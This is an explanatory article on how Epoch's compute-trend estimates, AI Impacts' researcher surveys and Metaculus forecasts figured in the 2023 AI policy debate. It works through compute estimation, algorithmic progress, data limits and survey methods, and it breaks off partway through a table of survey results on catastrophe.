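# How AI trend data, expert surveys and forecasts were used in policy debate in 2023

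## The numbers that existed when ChatGPT appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Within months, ministers, legislators and newspaper editors in several countries wanted to know how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was improving and whether it could become dangerous. A few organisations outside government had already been producing relevant figures by measuring the computing power that goes into AI models, surveying AI researchers about the future, and collecting forecasts of when machines would match people. Many people who argued about AI policy in 2023 used these figures.

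It is harder to tell whether the figures made any difference. A warning that AI might cause human extinction sounds more serious when it includes the median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance. But in 2023 the warning also came from famous scientists, and anyone with a web browser could try the technology.

### Who made the numbers

Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* says that a group of volunteers began gathering data on machine-learning models in 2021 and founded the organisation in April 2022, after their paper on computing trends did well. In *Announcing Epoch*, the founders said they wanted to inform the strategy of grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers.

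The paper that did well was *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). It covered 123 milestone systems and estimated that the computing used to train them had doubled about every six months since 2010. In November 2022, *Will we run out of data?* (Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of data that people have produced. Its later revisions use models up to 2024, so a figure taken from it today may not have been available in 2023. Epoch also kept a public database of notable models, which had over 300 entries in its 2022 form and passed 800 during 2023. Epoch AI now puts it at over 3,500.

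Epoch published *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) on 12 December, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, though people often group it with these earlier papers. Erdil and Besiroglu measured algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They estimated that in computer vision, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

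AI Impacts is a research group that says it answers "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Its researcher Katja Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

AI Impacts published its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the edition that mattered in 2023, on 4 August 2022. The organisers wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered. Among other things, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence", and how likely advanced AI was to have a very bad outcome.

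Metaculus, a website founded in 2015, collects people's probability forecasts on defined questions and combines them into a single forecast for each question. In 2022 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes.

Two Metaculus questions were later quoted often. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which used a more demanding definition, opened that August. By the time ChatGPT appeared, forecasters had been revising their answers to both for more than two years.

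The organizations producing these figures were more closely connected than their different methods suggest. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* records a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risk from advanced AI among its causes. Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus $5.5 million in the summer of 2022, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had earlier led strategy at Metaculus. These ties don't make a doubling time wrong, but they do mean that the figures came from a fairly small circle that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously before most governments did. An official who saw Epoch and Metaculus point the same way was hearing from two connected organizations.

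### The events of 2023

Between late March and early December 2023 there were at least seven public occasions on which someone could have put these numbers to work:

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 16 May: a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, along with Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM.
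- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the main laboratories signed it.
- 25 July: the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
- 30 October: President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute.
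- 1–2 November: the UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the EU AI Act, which also uses a compute threshold.

Throughout 2023, the latest available ESPAI results came from answers that researchers gave between June and August 2022, before any of them had seen ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in the autumn of 2023 but published the results only in January 2024, after every event above.

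### How to read them

Training a model means adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs fit the training data, and every adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole training run. If a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) and each chip performs 10^14 operations a second, the run takes roughly 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In the 2023 laws that refer to a model's training compute, the term means this total, not the speed of the chips, which is measured in FLOP per second.

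Sevilla and colleagues chose compute because it is the easiest driver of machine learning progress to quantify. They called it a proxy for progress, since it measures an input to a model rather than what the model can do. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability if one team has better algorithms or cleaner data.

Growth in compute is usually stated as a doubling time, and small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Compute that doubles every 20 months, about the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010, grows eightfold in five years. With a doubling time of six months, it grows about a thousandfold over the same period.

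The surveys raise a different difficulty because respondents disagree, and their answers can be summarized in more than one way. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, or sum divided by five, is 14%. If the highest answer rose from 50% to 95%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would stay at 5%. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5% and the mean was 14%. Both are honest summaries, but a speaker who wants to alarm people will probably cite the mean, and listeners rarely ask which one they heard.

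Probability forecasts are easy to misjudge after the fact. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance is not proved wrong when it happens. The way to test her forecasts is to check whether about twenty of every hundred events she put at 20% occur. The arrival of general AI is a single event, so forecasts of it cannot be tested this way, and nobody can score them until it happens.

The headline figure for a date forecast is only the median, which is a poor summary when the probability is spread over many years. At one point, when 1,663 people had answered Metaculus's "weakly general" question, the median was May 2027. A quarter of the probability fell before the end of December 2025 and another quarter after May 2030, including 1.5% after 2200.

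Survey answers are also probabilities, and most of the people who give them have no practice in estimating probabilities. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace asks readers to treat the answers as rough estimates, and says that analyzing the issues more closely is often better than acting on the exact figures.

### What it means to use a number

Scholars of government disagreed about what it means for an official to "use" research long before ChatGPT. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguished seven senses of the word. Later writers commonly work with three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

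Evidence is used instrumentally when it changes a decision. For example, an official who must choose the amount of compute above which developers have to report might look up the largest training runs on record and set the threshold just above them. With different data, she would have set a different threshold.

Conceptual use changes how officials see a problem, often without leading to a particular decision. For example, an official who has thought of AI as software might see a chart of training compute and start to ask who owns the chips. Carol Weiss thought research mostly had this kind of effect in government, and wrote in 1977 that officials use it more for orientation than for solutions. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between education research and policy, thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. Grace's main defence of her survey is similar, and the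 exact percentage hardly matters to it. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and that even uncertain guesses from researchers are enough to show that this assumption was wrong.

Symbolic use supports a position that someone already holds. Boswell (2008), in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, drew on EU immigration policy to argue that organisations are just as likely to value knowledge for symbolic use as for adjusting what they do. She separated two motives, substantiating a preference and gaining legitimacy. A senator who wants a licensing agency for AI substantiates that preference by finding a survey that makes the case look solid. An organisation gains legitimacy when people can see that it has expertise. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created only in February 2023, had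 an obvious interest in looking well informed about AI by the November summit, whatever its officials thought of the figures. Weiss had also noticed a tactical version, in which officials cite ongoing research as a reason to delay action.

The different kinds of use overlap. A chart that changes one reader's mind can be mere decoration in someone else's speech. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) concluded that "use" is an elusive idea that varies between policy settings.

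### Why a citation proves little

A footnote looks the same in all three cases. It shows that the writer knew of a source and wanted readers to know of it too, but not whether she found it before making up her mind or went looking for it afterwards. Policy papers also pass through many hands, so the person who added the reference may not have made the decision.

Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* opens by stating that Epoch "had a direct impact on government policies", which is a stronger claim than having been cited. It lists consultations and collaborations with the UK department and with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a discussion of Epoch's work in a UK paper on frontier AI, and written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. That is real access for an organisation less than two years old, but every item is a contact or a mention, and the report names no decision that would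 have gone differently without Epoch. The report also invites large donations, which gave Epoch a reason to describe its influence in strong terms.

AI Impacts has kept a list of notable places that cited the 2022 survey. When the list was last updated, in late May 2023, it had ten entries, nine of them from 2023. They included pieces in the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Politico. The survey had been public since August 2022, so the timing suggests that journalists began writing about AI because of ChatGPT and then found the survey's numbers to cite. That fits symbolic use quite well. The timing would look the same if the survey had startled some of those journalists into writing, and we can't tell from a list of titles which happened.

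Citation counts can also understate a study's influence. Officials who have absorbed an idea over several years often can't say which study it came from, and they don't cite it. Lennart Heim, one of the founders of Epoch, also led research on compute at RAND, a policy research organisation. Knowledge that people like him bring to meetings and drafts may never be cited.

Nobody observed whether people would have believed the same claims about AI less, or acted on them less, without the numbers. A proper test would keep the speaker, the audience and the month the same and remove only the figure. It would also measure belief and action separately, because a legislator may find a 5% risk of extinction credible and do nothing about it, or vote for a reporting rule while doubting every forecast she has heard. A number might even lower belief, since opponents can attack a survey's 17% response rate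 more easily than a respected scientist's plain warning, which has no such specific weakness.

Researchers had estimated the growth of training compute before Epoch did. Dario Amodei, who testified in July 2023, had published an estimate with Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018. Sevilla and colleagues recount that it was based on 15 systems and gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, much faster than Epoch's. If Epoch had never existed, officials might well have quoted that estimate instead.

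Two of the listed events differ in how much they depended on numbers. The extinction statement of 30 May consisted of one sentence and its signatories, with no figures, and newspapers around the world reported it. The executive order's reporting rule used a compute threshold, which required a number, although its drafters could have got one from the laboratories.

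## Measured trends in compute, algorithms and training data

Most machine-learning papers do not report how much compute the training took, and the companies with the largest models have often kept the figure private. Epoch's database therefore combines reported values with many estimates. Epoch publishes its estimation methods, so outsiders can repeat the calculations and see where they rely on guesses.

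### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. That gives a rule of thumb:

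training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained on about 300 billion tokens, has 175 billion parameters. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens count each time. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the parameters in that part count.

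The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the peak speed of each chip. Chips run well below their peak speed in real training, so Epoch also multiplies by utilisation, the share of peak speed that they achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI said that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that Epoch thinks OpenAI used. With 86,400 seconds in a day and a utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

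OpenAI reported neither the number format nor the utilisation. At 50% utilisation, which Epoch also considers normal for a large training run, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch's assumptions about utilisation have varied. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but according to a footnote in Epoch's summary of the 2022 trends paper, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%. Because hardware-based estimates require such guesses, Epoch uses them only when it cannot count operations.

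When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch may estimate the model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would have produced the undisclosed model's scores. This only works if the developer's algorithms and data were about as good as those of other developers. A company with better algorithms needs less compute for the same score, so Epoch would overestimate the compute it used. Epoch also warns researchers to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates are themselves based on scores.

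Epoch gives each entry a confidence label, which it treats as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch labels GPT-4 Speculative and estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The interval runs from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's total, to about 6 × 10^26. It includes both the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US executive order.

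A growth trend can be much more reliable than the individual estimates behind it. Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and refitted their trend lines, repeating this a thousand times. They chose that range because two methods of estimating the same model had differed by about that much. Errors of this size barely change the slope of a trend that rises ten-billion-fold in twelve years. They would matter if the estimates for recent years, when developers have disclosed least, were all too high or all too low.

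These figures cover only the final training run. Failed attempts and preliminary experiments also use compute, but papers rarely mention them, so each entry understates the total compute used to develop the model.

### Three eras, and one very fast estimate

Systems in the 2022 dataset had to learn from data, show experimental results and advance the state of the art. They also had to be notable, for instance for having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or wide deployment. Because citations take years to accumulate, Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They warned that the dataset was biased "in a number of important ways" and probably contained mistakes.

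"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three periods. Before about 2010, compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Growth then sped up with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, a few company projects, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, used around a hundred times more compute than other systems at the time.

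| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |

The six-month doubling time that people usually quote from this paper, equivalent to fourfold growth a year, comes from the middle row. The policy debate of 2023 was about the few largest models, for which the paper gave a doubling time of about ten months (third row), or about 2.3-fold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that this estimate was uncertain. They had first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off that reproduced their selection, and they said the slower growth might be noise.

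Doubling every six months was also far slower than the 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and Compute*, the 2018 estimate by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute about 200,000 times instead of a thousand. The difference came mostly from the years measured. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to nearly the same period as OpenAI's, from late 2012 to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. That period ended with AlphaGo's successors, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, so growth measured from that point looked slow. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled after OpenAI's article came out, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model of 2017.

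By the start of 2022, published doubling times for training compute in the past decade included 3.4 months, six months, ten months and more than two years. The estimates differed mostly because analysts chose different years and models.

### Was growth at the frontier slowing?

In 2023 Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, analysed Epoch AI's data and found that compute growth among frontier models had slowed after about 2017. Epoch cited his finding and reported a similar result in its 2024 update of the compute trends, which used three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 paper.

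Epoch had by then changed its definition of a frontier model. In 2022 it had looked for systems that used far more training compute than others of the same date. The series therefore began with the very large game-playing systems of 2015 to 2017, and this high starting point lowered the growth rate it showed. In 2024 Epoch counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The new series goes back to 2010, when even the largest models were small, and a single unusually large system affects it less.

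With this definition, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). Epoch found strong evidence that growth slowed during this period, and put the rate after 2018 at 4.2 times a year. For notable models of all sizes, the rate since 2010 was 4.1 times a year. Compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, but Epoch thinks they were catching up with the rest of the field. For the largest language models, growth slowed to about 5 times a year after mid-2020. Epoch recommended summarizing these trends as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

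The growth rate of 4.2 times a year leaves out two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch had a decent reason to exclude them, since most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which isn't how developers train most models. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year. After five years, growth at the higher rate yields more than three times as much compute as growth at the lower rate. Epoch said it was not confident in its reading of the slowdown. Lohn's finding and Epoch's summary can be reconciled, since growth slowed from a very high rate to one that was still high.

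Epoch also tested the trend by projecting constant growth from GPT-3 in May 2020 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of four times a year would have put the largest model at 1 × 10^25 FLOP by then, and growth of five times a year at 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate is labelled Speculative and Epoch already knew it when it chose the growth rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had to allow for growth of anywhere between 3 and 7 times a year, which puts the largest model of March 2023 between roughly 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A tenfold range is still a respectable forecast for nearly three years ahead, and it more fairly reflects what an official could have learned from the trend at the time.

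### Inferring algorithmic progress

Researchers can estimate compute from evidence such as a parameter count or an electricity bill. They usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any error elsewhere in the calculation becomes part of an estimate made this way.

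The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much compute later methods need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the level set by AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs from public code, stopped each when it matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

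Small choices considerably affected the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown reported. AlexNet's original training ran for 90 passes through the data, but it had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the reported gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the later models learn, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

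In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the paper behind Epoch's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) raised a deeper problem with measuring progress at a fixed performance level, which is that the result depends on the level chosen. If the target is easy, old designs can reach it with modestly more compute, and new algorithms look unimportant. If it is hard enough, old designs may not reach it with any amount of compute, and algorithms seem to explain everything. They calculated that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten.

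Erdil and Besiroglu compared published image classifiers without choosing a single target. They fitted an equation that predicts a classifier's accuracy from its training compute, amount of data and publication year. If a 2020 model beats a 2015 model that had the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to the publication year, which stands in for better algorithms. They then converted the size of this effect into an amount of compute. Their nine-month halving time has a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Compute needs fall eightfold a year at the short end of that interval and by less than a third a year at the long end.

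Nine months was for image recognition, and it was the estimate that existed during the events of 2023, when everyone was talking about language models. Epoch and its collaborators published a language estimate only in March 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as a model grows:

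L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year even when the real ones stay the same, so a billion-parameter model from 2023 counts as larger than one from 2015.

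Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so their growth rates add. If better algorithms double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Of the roughly 90 versions of the equation they tried, the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

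At this rate, algorithms would have made training about 22,000 times more efficient over nine years. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they saw no gain even half that large anywhere in their data. They also found that growth in compute and datasets had contributed more than algorithms, accounting for 60–95% of the improvement.

### Why the newer estimates disagree

Work since then has widened the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will be able to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At 3 times a year, a training run that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^23 in five years. At 60 times a year, it would need about 10^17, far less than Epoch's estimate for ImageGPT. The second extrapolation should not be taken literally, but the rate of decline determines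 how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date.

Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 2024 language paper covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included the later phases too. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. The analysis fitted a trend line to models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and found that compute needs fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This measures how fast the most compute-efficient follower catches up with a capability that someone else has already shown. Followers can learn a lot from leaders, sometimes by training directly on the leader's outputs, so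 catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier.

Epoch's own new estimate used a broader measure of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To estimate how many points a model gains from extra compute with the algorithms unchanged, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama.

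The model families gained an average of 0.168 points for each unit of compute on a logarithmic scale. Frontier models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained. Dividing the second number by the first and converting back from logarithms gives e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year. Using only the first Llama family gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspected a problem with Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to drop it. The estimate is rough, since replacing one family of four models with another can move it from 4 to 20.

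*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a different method and estimated a rate of about 3.5 times a year. Its data came from METR, a group that tests AI systems on tasks and records how long a skilled human would need for each. The estimate is close to the 2024 language result of about 2.7 times, although it too relies on only two families of models to estimate the effect of compute.

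The method that all these estimates share may also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers do not allocate compute at random. A team that thinks it has a good algorithm may well train at a different scale, and outsiders can see how much compute it used but not how good the algorithm is. A fitted equation will then confuse the effect of compute with the effect of algorithm quality.

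The most damaging evidence comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the period's main innovations to look for the 22,000-fold gain. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten together. They estimated from other papers that the untested innovations would contribute less than another factor of ten, which puts the total at small scale below 100.

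Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind all the well-known chatbots, and it gradually replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017 and a higher one for those of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, they attributed 88% of the progress they could reconstruct to the switch to transformers and a later correction to how developers balance model size against data.

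The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's count, so the extrapolated figures for 2023 are much less certain than the small-scale ones. But if gains depend on scale, as the small-scale results alone suggest, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. A statement such as "compute requirements halve every eight months" is then incomplete unless it specifies the scale and the older method used for comparison. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

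If compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the standard equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities would then level off. It is hard to distinguish the two using past data, because compute has always grown as algorithms improved.

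Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concedes much of this, calling the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and their statistical assumptions dubious. It still holds that almost all the evidence points to compute requirements falling by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more. This assessment seems right. The evidence for fast progress is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate, and in 2023 the evidence for particular rates was weaker than a figure like "nine months" suggests.

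### Will the text run out?

More compute is of limited use without more data. From 2022, after DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, developers adopted the rule of increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. If compute grows fourfold or fivefold a year, the dataset must slightly more than double each year, but the amount of human-written text grows far more slowly.

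In the 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated when AI developers would exhaust the supply of training data. They expected high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and higher-quality web pages, to run out first, probably before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060. A reader in 2023 could conclude that the main input to AI progress would run out within about three years, whereas the compute trends suggested that progress would continue.

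In its 2024 revision, Epoch AI pushed the date back. It estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The change came mainly from new research rather than new text. Other researchers had since shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as good for training as curated collections, and that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss.

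A rough calculation gives a similar date. Chinchilla's rule works out at about 20 tokens for each parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 540 times Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model at the end of 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run grew five times a year, it would reach that level in late 2027, and at four times a year in mid-2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests, which makes the models cheaper to run, would use 300 trillion tokens sooner.

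The first deadline has passed, and no shortage is visible in the results. According to Ho, Denain and colleagues, the capabilities of frontier models rose faster after the spring of 2024 than before. This does not quite refute the 2022 forecast. Developers may have used up high-quality text as Villalobos and colleagues defined it and moved on to other sources, including text written by AI models. Leading companies rarely disclose the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check. But many people wrongly inferred from the forecast that progress would slow down when the high-quality text ran out. They assumed that developers would keep using data as they did in 2022.

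### Where compute growth stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Its chart comes from Epoch, so the report gives Epoch's estimates wider authority but does not independently confirm them. Its wording about the largest runs is cautious, because growth of four- or fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra onwards would have brought them close to 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025.

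Epoch AI has attributed the growth in training compute since 2018 to larger clusters of chips, faster chips and longer training runs. According to its checks on that analysis, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models. This kind of growth requires money and electricity in a way that better algorithms don't, which is one reason not to assume the trend will continue indefinitely.

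Training compute is hardest to estimate for the newest models. OpenAI has not published the figure for its reasoning models o1 and o3, and Google has not published it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing what succeeds. To use the formula with the factor of 6, an outsider needs to know how many tokens the model produced during this training, and only the developer knows that. Test scores don't help much either, because they depend partly on the compute these models use while answering. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* had to limit its estimate of compute growth to the models in METR's data for which Epoch had a figure. The missing models are probably not a random sample, since the leading companies tend to have the most reason to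 keep their figures secret.

### From compute to capability and harm

Epoch AI calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", and larger training runs do produce better models on average, but the relationship is loose. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their capability scores and found one in April 2024, after which the frontier rose almost twice as fast as before. They attribute the faster progress to the spread of reasoning models. Their test gives false alarms in 38% of simulations without any real change, but METR's separate data show a similar acceleration in 2024. Epoch's figures show no comparable change in the growth of training compute, so the compute trend alone would not have revealed the acceleration.

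A general capability score is a poor predictor of performance on any one task. The same researchers found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. An official worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons can learn whether a model has the relevant abilities only by testing for them.

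Harm is even harder to infer from compute trends, because it also depends on who can get hold of a model, what they want to do with it and what stands in their way, none of which the trends measure. A compute trend can make a warning more urgent for someone who already believes that much more capable systems would be dangerous, since it suggests that such systems may come soon. But it isn't evidence that they would be dangerous, and it can't be used to estimate whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 5% or 50%, which are figures that came from asking people.

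## Surveys of AI researchers on timelines and extinction

The best-known survey figures come from the ESPAI, AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes both the 2022 and 2023 editions. A preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives fuller results for the questions about extinction.

### How the survey worked

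For the 2022 edition, AI Impacts gathered the addresses of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It wrote to a randomly chosen half of them and left the other half to another survey team. The invitation described the topic in broad terms and did not mention risk. After some experimenting, AI Impacts offered $50 to people who completed the survey in the final round. Of the 738 people who responded, 536 finished.

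The survey software showed most respondents a random selection of the questions, partly to keep the survey short and partly so that AI Impacts could word the same question differently for different groups. Because the groups were random, any difference between their answers comes from either the wording or chance. This design also meant that some questions were answered by few people. In 2022, 559 people answered a question about AI's long-run effect on humanity, but only 149 and 162 answered the two questions about extinction.

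AI Impacts ran the next edition of its survey in October 2023. It wrote to every author it could find from six publication venues, where in 2022 it had written to half the authors from two. It got 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Most of the questions were the same, so the 2023 results are a useful check on the 2022 ones.

### What the catastrophe questions asked

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. In one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the 2022 averages as 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14%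 for extremely bad. Of the respondents, 48% put at least 10% on the extremely bad outcome, and a quarter put it at zero.

"Extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that were more direct and asked each respondent at most one of them. The first asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and serious loss of human power, which the survey called "disempowerment". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 2023 edition added a third question, which repeated the first but specified "within the next 100 years".

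| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | 2023: share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
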